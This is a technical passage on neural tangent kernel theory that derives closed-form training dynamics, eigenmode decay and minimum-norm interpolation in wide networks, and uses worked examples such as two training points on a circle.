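Lee and colleagues remove this restriction by using the exponential decay of the error, which requires assuming λₘᵢₙ > 0. Their bound covers all times t ≥ 0, although Arora and colleagues describe the earlier proofs, including this one, as valid only for finite training time. The two papers' results differ more in what they compare. Lee and colleagues show that the network stays close to its own linearisation, which still contains the random initial output f₀ and, at finite width, the random initial kernel K₀. Deriving the formula k(x, X)K⁻¹y also requires replacing K₀ by its limit and accounting for f₀.

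Arora and colleagues compare the trained network directly with the kernel predictor. They multiply the network's output by a small number κ so that it starts close to zero. Unlike the large α in lazy training, a small multiplier means the weights must move further to produce the same prediction, so the kernel changes more. In the toy network the change in s² is proportional to 1/(κ²m), so the width must grow faster than 1/κ² to keep this change small. The theorem therefore requires a width polynomial in 1/κ, as well as in n, 1/λₘᵢₙ, the depth and log(1/δ), and 1/κ is itself polynomial in 1/ε. Under these conditions, the trained network and the kernel predictor differ by at most ε at a given test input of length one, with probability at least 1 − δ.

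The guarantee covers one test input at a time. Because the required width depends on δ only through log(1/δ), a union bound extends the guarantee to exponentially many test inputs with a moderate increase in width. Arora and colleagues use this to conclude that a sufficiently wide network has essentially the same test error as its kernel.

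## Solving the training equation with the matrix exponential

With the kernel matrix K fixed, the training equation has an explicit solution. The derivation below assumes that the network outputs zero everywhere before training; a non-zero initial output f₀ adds further terms.

### The solution on the training inputs

Because the labels do not change, the training errors rₜ = fₜ(X) − y follow

drₜ/dt = −Krₜ, with r₀ = −y.

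With a single example, K is a number s and the solution is ordinary exponential decay, rₜ = e^(−st)r₀. With several examples the errors are coupled, because reducing the error on one example changes the predictions on the others. Eigenvectors remove the coupling. Since K is symmetric, it has n orthogonal eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of length one, with Kuᵢ = sᵢuᵢ. Taking the inner product of the equation with uᵢ gives

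d(uᵢᵀrₜ)/dt = −uᵢᵀKrₜ = −sᵢ(uᵢᵀrₜ).

Each component of the error therefore decays by itself, as uᵢᵀrₜ = e^(−sᵢt)uᵢᵀr₀. The matrix exponential collects these n decays in one matrix:

e^(−Kt) = Σᵢ e^(−sᵢt)uᵢuᵢᵀ.

It has the same eigenvectors as K, with e^(−sᵢt) in place of sᵢ. (Taking the exponential of each entry of −Kt would give a different matrix.) The power series I − Kt + (Kt)²/2 − … leads to the same result, because every power of K multiplies uᵢ by the same power of sᵢ. In this notation rₜ = −e^(−Kt)y, and adding the labels gives

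fₜ(X) = (I − e^(−Kt))y.

At t = 0 the exponential is the identity and the outputs are zero, as they should be. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the exponential tends to zero as t grows, and the outputs tend to the labels. In the original paper, Jacot and colleagues give a correct compact formula, but their expansion into separate components has a plus sign where a minus sign belongs, so at t = 0 it gives 2y − f₀(X) instead of f₀(X).

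### The solution at any input

At an input x outside the training set, the prediction changes at the rate

dfₜ(x)/dt = −k(x, X)rₜ = k(x, X)e^(−Kt)y.

The right-hand side no longer contains any unknown, so we only have to integrate it from 0 to t. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the integral of the exponential is (1 − e^(−st))/s, and for the whole matrix it is K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt)). Hence

fₜ(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))y.

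If x is one of the training inputs, k(x, X)K⁻¹ is a row of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the earlier one. As t goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes and

fₜ(x) → k(x, X)K⁻¹y,

which is the ridgeless estimator. The loss contained no penalty, and the derivation did not use the fact that this estimator has the smallest norm. At finite t the prediction still differs from the limit, and stopping there acts as a form of regularisation.

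If K has a zero eigenvalue, the corresponding term drops out of the prediction, as it does in ridge regression, and the limit is k(x, X)K⁺y.

The parameters of the linearised network have a solution of the same kind. If J is the matrix whose rows are the initial gradients at the training inputs, Lee and colleagues' formula becomes, for zero initial output,

θₜ − θ₀ = JᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))y.

A tutorial by RBC Borealis, a research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, illustrates the formula with a ReLU network of 15,000 hidden units and 45,001 parameters. When the parameters from the formula are used in the actual network instead of its linearisation, the predictions differ slightly from the labels, and the differences shrink as the network gets wider.

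### Two training points on a circle

We use the kernel of the one-hidden-layer ReLU network with both layers trained, k = u a(u) + b(u), where u is the cosine of the angle between two unit-length inputs. The training inputs lie on the unit circle at 0 and 60 degrees, with labels 1 and 0 respectively. We want the prediction at 30 degrees.

The kernel is 2 for identical inputs, 2/3 + √3/(2π) ≈ 0.942 for inputs 60 degrees apart and about 1.603 for inputs 30 degrees apart. So K has 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2 + 0.942 = 2.942, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2 − 0.942 = 1.058. The label vector is an equal mixture of the two directions, (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1), and therefore

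fₜ(X) = ½(1 − e^(−2.942t))(1, 1) + ½(1 − e^(−1.058t))(1, −1).

At t = 1 the two exponentials are 0.053 and 0.347, so the bracketed terms are 0.947 and 0.653. The output at 0 degrees is half their sum, 0.800, and the output at 60 degrees is half their difference, 0.147.

The test input is equally far from both training inputs, so k(x, X) = (1.603, 1.603). This row is orthogonal to (1, −1), and only the direction (1, 1) contributes to the prediction:

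fₜ(x) = (1.603/2.942)(1 − e^(−2.942t)) = 0.545(1 − e^(−2.942t)).

It equals 0.516 at t = 1 and tends to 0.545 as t grows. The limit is slightly above the average label, 0.5, because the kernel decreases nonlinearly with the angle. Its value at 30 degrees is 1.603, which is higher than 1.471, the average of its values at 0 and 60 degrees.

The final function has coefficients K⁻¹y = (0.643, −0.303) and squared norm yᵀK⁻¹y = 0.643. The direction (1, 1) contributes 0.170 of this norm and the direction (1, −1) contributes 0.473, although the labels contain equal amounts of both.

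The same formula gives the whole course of training. The table also includes a test input at 90 degrees, outside the arc between the two examples.

| Time t | Output at 0° (label 1) | Output at 60° (label 0) | Prediction at 30° | Prediction at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.591 | 0.180 | 0.420 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.147 | 0.516 | −0.087 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.059 | 0.543 | −0.208 |
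| 5 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.545 | −0.278 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0.545 | −0.281 |

The output at 60 degrees starts at the correct value and moves away from it before returning. Early in training, the error at 0 degrees raises the predictions at all nearby inputs, and the slower direction (1, −1) separates the two examples only later. The prediction at 90 degrees rises to about 0.03, crosses zero near t = 0.51 and ends at −0.281. So a prediction can reverse direction during training even though the error along each eigenvector only shrinks.

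### Steps of finite size

Actual gradient descent moves in steps of some size η. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) expands the effect of one step on the output in powers of η. The term of order η contains the tangent kernel, and the term of order η² contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. A linearised network has no such second derivatives, so one step turns its errors r into exactly (I − ηK)r. After j steps from zero output, the predictions are

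f(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹(I − (I − ηK)ʲ)y.

The power (I − ηK)ʲ thus replaces e^(−Kt), with t = ηj. (Lee and colleagues mistakenly replace the exponential with I − (I − ηK)ʲ.) The power and the exponential nearly agree for small steps, because 1 − ηs ≈ e^(−ηs). In the example on the circle, 100 steps of size 0.01 give the outputs 0.802 and 0.147, while gradient flow gives 0.800 and 0.147 at t = 1.

Larger steps change the path. The factor 1 − ηs, by which each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector, is negative once η exceeds 1/s, so the prediction overshoots and the error alternates in sign. All the components still shrink, and training ends at the same ridgeless estimator, exactly when

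η < 2/λₘₐₓ,

where λₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue of K. At η = 2/λₘₐₓ the error along the top eigenvector flips its sign for ever without getting smaller, and above that value it grows without limit if the labels have any component in that direction. In the example the threshold is 2/2.942 ≈ 0.68. With η = 0.7, the error along (1, 1) grows by 6% at every step, even though the error along (1, −1) falls by almost three quarters.

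The theorem of Lee and colleagues bounds the step size by 2/(λₘᵢₙ + λₘₐₓ), which is below this threshold. A step size equal to this bound makes the factors for the largest and smallest eigenvalues equal in size and opposite in sign, which gives the fastest guaranteed decay for a fixed step. In the example, the bound is 0.5 and the factors are −0.471 and 0.471. The largest eigenvalue limits the step size and the smallest determines how fast the slowest component decays, so the number of steps needed grows in proportion to λₘₐₓ/λₘᵢₙ.

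Networks of finite width can survive steps above 2/λₘₐₓ, because their kernels change. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analysed the linear toy network with one example at x = 1, this time with the label 0. One step changes its output f and its tangent kernel s at the same time:

f → (1 − ηs + η²f²/m)f,

s → s + (ηf²/m)(ηs − 4).

Suppose m = 10,000, s = 2, f = 1 and η = 1.5, so the threshold 2/s is 1. At first the output doubles in size and changes sign with each step, reaching a size of about 57 after seven steps. By then f²/m has grown large enough to lower the kernel below 2/η. The output then shrinks towards the label, and the kernel settles near 0.15. Lewkowycz and colleagues showed that the toy network recovers in this way up to a step size of about 4/s, and they measured a limit of about 12/λₘₐₓ in ReLU networks. The fixed-kernel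 solution describes none of this behaviour. If the width goes to infinity while the number of steps is fixed, the kernel stays constant and the error keeps growing.

### Why shared patterns come first

Each eigenvector uᵢ of K is a pattern of values on the training inputs. The kernel extends it to a function on all inputs, φᵢ(x) = k(x, X)uᵢ/sᵢ, which equals uᵢ on the training set. In terms of these functions, the solution is

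fₜ(x) = Σᵢ (1 − e^(−sᵢt))(uᵢᵀy)φᵢ(x).

Physicists call these independently evolving components modes. The labels determine how much of each mode the final function contains, and the mode's eigenvalue determines how quickly training adds it. The error in mode i falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its initial value after a time 1/sᵢ. The squared kernel norm of φᵢ is uᵢᵀKuᵢ/sᵢ² = 1/sᵢ, so gradient flow fits modes with small norm before those with large norm.

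The eigenvalue s = uᵀKu is a sum of kernel values weighted by products of the entries of its pattern u, so it is large when u gives the same sign to many inputs that have large kernel values with each other. For 100 inputs of length one in 100 dimensions, each at 60 degrees to all the others, the pattern that gives every input the same value has the eigenvalue 2 + 99 × 0.942 ≈ 95.3. Every pattern whose values add up to zero has the eigenvalue 2 − 0.942 = 1.058. Training reduces the error in the common value to 1% of its initial size by t = 0.05, but takes until t = 4.4 to do the same for the differences between examples. The common error shrinks faster because each example's gradient also reduces the error on the other 99, whereas most of these effects cancel when the examples need opposite changes.

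On the circle, the shared patterns are the slowly varying ones. For 100 evenly spaced inputs, symmetry makes the eigenvectors of K sines and cosines. With the same ReLU kernel, the constant pattern has an eigenvalue of about 61, a wave with one cycle around the circle has 50, one with two cycles has 16 and one with four cycles has 1.7. Fitting four cycles therefore takes about nine times as long as fitting two. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) derives the general rate for inputs on a sphere. In d dimensions the non-zero eigenvalues fall like 1/qᵈ as the frequency q grows, and like 1/qᵈ⁺² or faster if training changes only the last layer. Without biases, the eigenvalues for odd frequencies from three upwards are zero, so a one-hidden-layer ReLU network in the kernel regime never learns those waves. For smooth activations such as tanh, according to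 *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues instead fall exponentially with frequency, which makes high frequencies prohibitively slow to learn.

"Shared" here means shared under the kernel, and such a pattern may not predict well on new data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects the fast modes with shortcut features, properties that predict the training labels but fail elsewhere, such as the background of a photograph. If a shortcut is a top mode and the labels correlate with it, gradient descent learns it early.

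The modes also explain why some labels take longer to fit than others on the same inputs. Since the errors in different modes are orthogonal, the loss at time t is

½ Σᵢ e^(−2sᵢt)(uᵢᵀy)².

The training error falls quickly if y lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. For random labels of ±1, the expected value of (uᵢᵀy)² is 1 for every eigenvector, so much of their squared length lies in slow modes. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved the corresponding formula for discrete steps in a wide ReLU network in which only the hidden weights change. They then trained networks on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10. The true labels aligned much better with the top eigenvectors than random labels did, and gradient descent fitted them faster. Training was slowest on labels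 chosen to lie along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. The difference in alignment explains why Zhang and colleagues had found that networks fit true labels faster than random ones. A bound based on λₘᵢₙ alone cannot explain this, because λₘᵢₙ does not depend on the labels.

### Following one mode on handwritten digits

Jacot and colleagues tested the predicted decay on 512 MNIST digits. They approximated the limiting kernel by the tangent kernel of a network of width 10,000 and computed its three leading modes on the digits, which had eigenvalues 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. These values are for a loss averaged over the examples. For the summed loss, they are multiplied by 512 and become 23.4, 0.55 and 0.40. The top eigenvalue is about 42 times the next one because its mode is almost constant across the digits. The gap also depends on the scale of the biases, which Jacot and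 colleagues multiplied by 0.1. Without this factor, the gap would have been about ten times as large, which would have slowed training because the top eigenvalue limits the step size for all the modes.

They then built a target that differed from the network's initial output by 0.5 times the mode with eigenvalue 0.00108. In the infinite-width limit, the error should stay proportional to this mode and decay as 0.5e^(−0.00108t), falling by a factor of e about every 930 units of time. The network would move to its target along a straight line in function space. At each time, they split the remaining error into a part along the mode and a part orthogonal to it. The theory predicts that the orthogonal part is zero.

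Jacot and colleagues ran two trials at each of the widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Wider networks deviated less from the straight line, and their error along the mode was closer to the predicted exponential. The narrower networks converged faster than predicted. They suggest this is because the tangent kernel of a narrow network grows during training, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. The test used a target made to isolate a single mode, so it confirms the decay law but does not show how the modes combine when a network learns to recognise digits.

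### When the slow modes never arrive

The eigenvalues of real problems usually cover an enormous range. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the result as a sharp split between directions that training fits quickly and directions it fits slowly. In *The proton structure one mode at a time*, Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026) measured the whole range for a fit from particle physics. They trained small networks with 763 parameters to reconstruct functions that describe how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. The 2,968 data points were synthetic, so the correct functions were known.

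Each data point in this problem is a weighted sum of values of the unknown functions, so the decay rates are the eigenvalues of a matrix that combines the tangent kernel with the sensitivity of the measurements. The networks were also far too narrow for the kernel to stay fixed from the start. It changed rapidly early in training and then settled, so Chiefa and colleagues froze it at epoch 15,000 (each epoch is one pass through the data, here a single gradient step). When they applied the exponential solution with this frozen kernel to freshly initialised networks, the results generally agreed well with actual training.

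There were about 106 modes, with decay times spanning about 14 orders of magnitude. The solution had resolved 8 modes by epoch 50, 17 by epoch 700 and 30 by epoch 20,000, when training stopped. Those 30 were enough to recover the correct functions within the estimated errors. Because the frozen kernel came from a network that had already learned from the data, the result supports the exponential solution for the late phase of training but not the claim that the initial kernel determines everything. Training can also stop far short of the limit t → ∞, since more than two thirds of the modes here would have needed longer than the whole run.

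## Why training ends at the minimum-norm interpolant

With the initial output again zero, the explicit solution of the training equation converges to k(x, X)K⁻¹y, and every other interpolant has a larger kernel norm. Gradient descent reaches this minimum without computing the norm because it can move the parameters of the linearised network in at most n directions.

### At most n directions of movement

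The linearised network has the gradient ∇f₀(x) at every parameter vector θ, so the gradient of its loss is

∇L(θ) = Σᵢ (fˡⁱⁿ(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ) ∇f₀(xᵢ) = Jᵀr,

where the rows of J are the gradients at the training inputs and r is the vector of training errors. The errors change during training, but the vectors ∇f₀(xᵢ) do not. Each step therefore adds a combination of the same n vectors, and at any time θ − θ₀ = Jᵀa for some vector a of n coefficients. In a network with a million weights and 1,000 examples, at least 999,000 independent directions remain in which training never moves the parameters.

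If K = JJᵀ is invertible, exactly one reachable point fits the labels, because the condition J(θ − θ₀) = y becomes Ka = y. Call this point θ*, and let θ′ be any other parameter vector that fits. Since the two give the same outputs on the training inputs, J(θ′ − θ*) = 0, and hence

⟨θ* − θ₀, θ′ − θ*⟩ = aᵀJ(θ′ − θ*) = 0.

By Pythagoras' theorem, θ′ is further from θ₀ than θ* is. So, of all the parameters that fit the data, gradient descent ends at those closest to θ₀. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives this argument for linear models, and *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (Jin and Montúfar, 2020) applies it to linearised networks.

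The argument requires only that the updates combine training gradients and that the training error goes to zero, so it needs neither the matrix exponential nor squared error. Gunasekar and colleagues show that any loss with a single, finite best prediction for each label leads to the same endpoint. One example is the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. Switching between such losses changes the path and speed of training but not the final function.

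### Parameter distance is kernel norm

The function that the linearised network computes is f(x) = ⟨∇f₀(x), θ − θ₀⟩, and its kernel norm is the length of the shortest vector v that gives the same function. That vector is θ − θ₀ itself. Any other v with the same function has the same inner product with every training gradient, so it differs from θ − θ₀ by something orthogonal to all of them. Since θ − θ₀ is a combination of those gradients, the extra part can only make v longer. Hence

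‖fₜ‖ = ‖θₜ − θ₀‖

throughout training. At the end, the squared distance is aᵀJJᵀa = yᵀK⁻¹y, the minimum that the static proof gave. For the two training points on the circle, yᵀK⁻¹y was 0.643, so the parameters travel a distance of about 0.60 by t = 1 and end at 0.80.

Gradient descent's update rule depends on Euclidean distance. The lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describe mirror descent, a family of methods in which each step minimises a linear approximation of the loss plus a measure of distance from the current parameters. Gradient descent is the case that uses squared Euclidean distance, and the kernel norm is that distance expressed in terms of functions.

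"Zero regularisation" therefore describes only the objective, and the training procedure still determines which interpolant is reached. Petersen and Zech show that with a ridge term of any positive strength, gradient descent on the linear model reaches the same estimator from every starting point, because the objective has a single minimiser. Any other optimiser that minimises the objective would reach it too. Without the ridge term, the endpoint depends on the starting point and the update rule, so different optimisers can produce different predictors from the same data, network and loss.

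### Mini-batches, momentum and adaptive methods

Practitioners rarely compute the gradient over the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent uses a random mini-batch of examples at each step. Its update is still a combination of training gradients, with zero coefficients for the examples left out. At an interpolant, every example's error is zero, so every mini-batch gradient is zero and the randomness disappears. Momentum adds a multiple of the previous step, which is also a combination of training gradients. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to Nesterov's accelerated method and conjugate gradients. If these methods start from the same point and converge to zero training error, they reach the same interpolant.

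Adaptive methods such as AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam generally don't end at the minimum-norm interpolant. They divide each coordinate of the gradient by the root of a running sum or average of its past squares, which generally takes the update out of the span of the training gradients. In the straight-line model with the single example x = 2 and label 5, gradient descent moves along the direction (1, 2) and ends at the line 1 + 2x. Adam's division removes the factor of 2 between the coordinates, so both weights grow equally and end at 5/3, giving the line 1.67 + 1.67x. This line also passes through the example, but the squared length of its weight vector is 5.56 instead of 5, although its largest weight is smaller.

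Wilson and colleagues proved more generally that if some multiple of the sign pattern of Jᵀy fits the labels, all three adaptive methods converge to it when started from zero. They found no simple formula for other cases. The size of the largest weight is a norm that does not come from an inner product, so no kernel corresponds to it. Kur and Pathak (2026) write in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* that the smallest interpolant under such norms generally has no closed form, whereas inner-product norms lead to formulas like k(x, X)K⁻¹y.

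Adaptive methods can reach solutions that predict very differently from the minimum-norm solution. Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification task in which each example has one feature equal to its label, 1 or −1, and two features that are always 1. Each positive example also has one private feature, shared with no other example, and each negative example has five. The adaptive methods give the first three features the same positive weight τ. On a new example with label y, the private features contribute nothing and the output is τ(y + 2), which is positive for both classes. The minimum-norm solution for a large training set has a weight near 1 on the label feature and weights near 0 on the constant ones, because the two classes push the constant weights in opposite directions. It therefore classifies every new example correctly.

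Small changes to such a task can reverse the ranking. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports simulations in which gradient descent reached the minimum-norm solution but in some settings assigned every new example to the positive class. Adam and a variant of AdaGrad reached different solutions, which were more accurate in most of these settings. Wilson and colleagues also compared the optimisers on four deep-learning tasks in image classification, language modelling and parsing, where the adaptive methods generalised worse even when their training loss was as low or lower. Those networks were not in the kernel regime, so the comparison shows that the choice of optimiser affects generalisation in practice but does not test the span argument.

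### Learning rates as part of the kernel

Some changes of optimiser keep the kernel description and only replace the kernel. Suppose each parameter has its own fixed learning rate, and let D be the diagonal matrix of the inverse rates. The update is then −D⁻¹∇L, and by a result of Gunasekar and colleagues training ends at the fitting parameters for which (θ − θ₀)ᵀD(θ − θ₀) is smallest. Moving a parameter with a low learning rate costs more in this distance. In terms of functions, the final predictor is the minimum-norm interpolant of the kernel

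k(x, x′) = ⟨∇f₀(x), D⁻¹∇f₀(x′)⟩.

Training the ReLU network with one hidden layer at learning rate η₁ for the hidden weights and η₂ for the output weights gives the kernel η₁ u a(u) + η₂ b(u). In the circle example, the prediction at 90 degrees is −0.281 with equal rates, −0.347 when only the output weights are trained, and −0.271 when only the hidden weights are trained. All three functions fit the two training labels exactly.

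Gunasekar and colleagues showed with small examples that an optimiser does not always find the closest interpolant in its own measure of distance. If the matrix D changes with the parameters, the endpoint can depend on the step size. Steepest descent, which chooses each step according to some norm, can miss the closest interpolant in that norm even with infinitely small steps. Their counterexample for steepest descent uses the norm (Σ|xᵢ|^(4/3))^(3/4).

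### Which functions have a small norm

The minimum-norm property says little until we know which functions the norm makes small. A kernel has eigenfunctions ψⱼ on the whole input distribution, just as the matrix K has eigenvectors on the training set. Averaging k(x, x′)ψⱼ(x′) over random inputs x′ returns μⱼψⱼ(x), where μⱼ is the eigenvalue. The review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, expresses the norm through these eigenvalues. In the notation here, a function f = Σⱼ cⱼψⱼ has

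‖f‖² = Σⱼ cⱼ²/μⱼ.

The rate at which the eigenvalues fall therefore determines how expensive fine detail is.

For the ReLU tangent kernel, the eigenvalues μⱼ decay like j^(−(d+1)/d). This is Bietti and Mairal's rate for a d-dimensional sphere, written in terms of the index j instead of frequency. In *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel Functions*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended this rate to general d-dimensional domains, a broad class of input distributions, and fully connected networks of any depth, since adding layers changes the constants but not the exponent.

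Counting waves converts the exponent into a degree of smoothness. In d dimensions there are about qᵈ independent waves with frequency up to q, so a wave of frequency q has an index j of about qᵈ, and its squared kernel norm grows like 1/μⱼ ≈ qᵈ⁺¹. Differentiating a wave s times multiplies its squared size by q²ˢ. The two factors match when s = (d + 1)/2, so the kernel norm behaves like a Sobolev norm of that order, which adds up a function's squared derivatives up to order s. This argument only compares growth rates and does not prove that the norms are equivalent.

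In one dimension the order is 1, and functions with kinks have finite norm. The order rises to 2 in three dimensions, and would be 392.5 for general functions of 784 pixel values, as in MNIST. Sobolev theory guarantees that a function is continuous only if the order exceeds d/2, and the kernel's order is always half a derivative above that threshold. Having a finite norm is therefore a mild condition in low dimensions that becomes severe as the dimension grows, unless the function depends on the inputs in some simpler way.

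### Straight segments and splines in one dimension

With a single input variable, the minimum-norm interpolant is easy to draw. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies the one-hidden-layer ReLU network with biases, training both layers under the NTK scaling from zero initial output. It proves that, for n equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1, a wide enough network ends up almost exactly on the straight segments joining neighbouring data points, with a largest gap at most of order √(log n)/(n − 1)². For comparison, a curve whose second derivative stays bounded between two inputs departs from the straight segment by at most order 1/n². Training must run for a time of order n log n to reach this solution, because the smallest eigenvalue of K falls like 1/n. Other kernels join the points differently. The interpolant of a Gaussian kernel, for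 example, is visibly curved.

Jin and Montúfar obtained a smoother curve from the same architecture. They used the scaling common in software, with no factor in front of the sum and a single learning rate, so wide networks behave as if only the output weights were trained. For zero initial output, the trained network is within order 1/√m of the function g that fits the data and minimises

∫ g″(x)²/ζ(x) dx,

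where the integral runs over the range of the training inputs. The factor 1/ζ(x) is a curvature penalty, and it depends on the distribution of the initial weights.

The penalty comes from the kinks of the hidden units. A ReLU unit with input weight w and bias b is linear except at x = −b/w, so the network can bend at x only by changing the output weights of units with kinks near x. Smaller changes are enough where there are many such units or their input weights are large. Minimising the sum of squared changes for a given curvature gives ζ(x) = p(x)E[w² | kink at x], where p is the density of the kinks. If the initial weights and biases are uniform over suitable intervals, ζ is constant and g is the natural cubic spline. With standard normal weights and biases, the penalty is 25 times as high at x = 2 as at x = 0, so the curve bends more near zero. Reducing the variance of the biases to 0.1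 raises that ratio to about 1,700.

A linear trend adds to the kernel norm but not to the integral, because the second derivative of a straight line is zero. The theorem therefore applies only after subtracting a particular line from the labels. When Jin and Montúfar skipped this step and added the steep line 10x + 10 to five data points, the gap between the network and the predicted curve stopped shrinking beyond 1,280 units, though it was still small compared with the trend.

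Whether training produces straight segments or a spline depends on the features it can use. Output weights contribute ramps, and the norm of a function built from ramps depends on its second derivative. Minimising the integral of that derivative's square gives a cubic spline. Hidden weights and biases contribute steps, because the derivative of the ReLU is a step, and the norm then depends on the function's first derivative. Minimising the integral of that derivative's square gives straight segments. Through the points (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the segments predict 0.5 at x = 0.5 and the natural spline predicts 0.69. Jin and Montúfar prove a similar result for d inputs, where a suitable initialisation leads to a penalty on derivatives of order (d + 3)/2, one order higher than when both layers contribute.

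### The same fit under a different norm

A linear regression problem shows how much can depend on the norm. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* to try to explain grokking, in which a model fits its training data early but predicts well on new data only much later. The labels are noiseless, y = Xβ, where X holds n examples with p independent Gaussian features and p is much larger than n. The true coefficient vector β is sparse, with about n/(2 log(p/n)) entries equal to 1 or −1 and the rest zero. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 features, about 109 entries are non-zero.

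They then constructed a family of norms indexed by a number κ. Each norm splits a coefficient vector into two parts and adds the sum of the absolute values in the first part to a multiple of the largest absolute value in the second, choosing the split that gives the smallest total. The multiple is proportional to 1/κ, so a larger κ reduces the norm of vectors with many entries of similar size. As n and p grow, the estimator recovers β exactly for every κ below 1, but for every κ above 1 its error in estimating β is as large as that of the all-zero vector. The training error is zero in both cases.

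These norms are not kernel norms. On the same problem, gradient descent started from zero finds the interpolant with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the projection of β onto the span of the n examples. This random subspace captures on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of β, so the average relative squared error is 1 − n/p, or 99% in the example with 100,000 features. The minimum-norm interpolant fits every label but learns almost nothing, because minimising the Euclidean norm favours spreading the signal over many coefficients, while the true signal is concentrated in a few.

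Changing the parametrisation can make gradient descent minimise a more suitable norm. In a diagonal linear network, each coefficient of the linear model is a product of trainable weights. According to earlier work that Kur and colleagues review, the scale and shape of the initial weights determine whether training favours a small Euclidean norm or a small sum of absolute values. As the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow ends at the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute values. No fixed kernel can reproduce this behaviour, because its predictions, k(x, X)K⁻¹y, are linear in the labels and that interpolant is not.

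## What the network's output before training leaves behind

Under the NTK scaling, the output f₀ of a wide network with standard random weights before training is a random Gaussian function of order one at every width. Training removes only part of f₀, so the network ends at the ridgeless estimator plus a remainder that differs from one random start to the next.

### The limit from any starting function

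The training errors now start at f₀(X) − y instead of −y, and they decay as rₜ = e^(−Kt)(f₀(X) − y). The prediction at x changes at the rate −k(x, X)rₜ. Integrating this rate and adding the initial value f₀(x) gives

fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X)K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt))(y − f₀(X)).

As t goes to infinity the exponential vanishes, and sorting the terms leaves

f∞(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − k(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X)].

Jacot and colleagues stated this limit in 2018. The term k(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X) is what kernel regression would predict at x if the labels were the values of f₀ at the training inputs. The bracket is therefore the error kernel regression makes in reconstructing f₀ from those values. This error is zero at the training inputs, so the network still fits every label. At an input whose kernel values with the training inputs are all close to zero, almost all of f₀(x) remains.

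In the example on the circle, the training inputs at 0 and 60 degrees have the labels 1 and 0, and the ridgeless estimator predicts 0.545 at 30 degrees. Suppose the network's initial outputs are 0.3 and −0.2 at the training inputs and 0.1 at the test input. Kernel regression on the initial outputs predicts 0.545 × (0.3 − 0.2) ≈ 0.054 at 30 degrees, so about 0.046 of the initial 0.1 remains after training. The trained network therefore predicts 0.590.

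Moving f₀ to the left-hand side shows what has minimum norm here:

f∞(x) − f₀(x) = k(x, X)K⁻¹(y − f₀(X)).

The change in the function is the minimum-norm interpolant of the residuals y − f₀(X), so of all the functions that fit the data, training reaches the one closest to f₀ in kernel norm. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proved this for networks in the kernel regime. In the example, the squared norm of the change is 0.256, compared with 0.643 from a zero start, because these initial outputs happen to be closer to the labels than zero is.

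The starting function can also be a deliberate choice, which Jin and Montúfar point out is a way to control the bias of the solution. If the network starts from an existing rough model of the data, training adds only the smallest correction that fits the labels. A random f₀ also acts as a starting model, but it is unrelated to the task.

### How much trained networks differ

The average of f₀ over the random weights is zero at every input, so the bracket also averages to zero. The mean prediction of many wide networks is therefore the ridgeless estimator, although no single network computes it.

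Lee and colleagues derived the spread around this mean. Let C(x, x′) be the covariance of the initial outputs at x and x′, which is Neal's kernel for random networks, and let q = K⁻¹k(X, x) be the weights that kernel regression gives to the n labels. The random part of the prediction is f₀(x) − qᵀf₀(X), and its variance is

C(x, x) − 2qᵀC(X, x) + qᵀC(X, X)q.

At a finite time t, the same formula holds with K⁻¹(I − e^(−Kt)) in place of K⁻¹. The predictions are Gaussian throughout training because each is a constant plus a linear function of the initial outputs, which are Gaussian.

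For the ReLU network on the circle, C(x, x′) is the function b(u) from its tangent kernel, so every initial output has a standard deviation of 1. At 30 degrees, training reduces the standard deviation to 0.197 by t = 1 and to 0.189 in the limit. At 90 degrees, which is outside the arc between the two examples, it falls only to 0.406.

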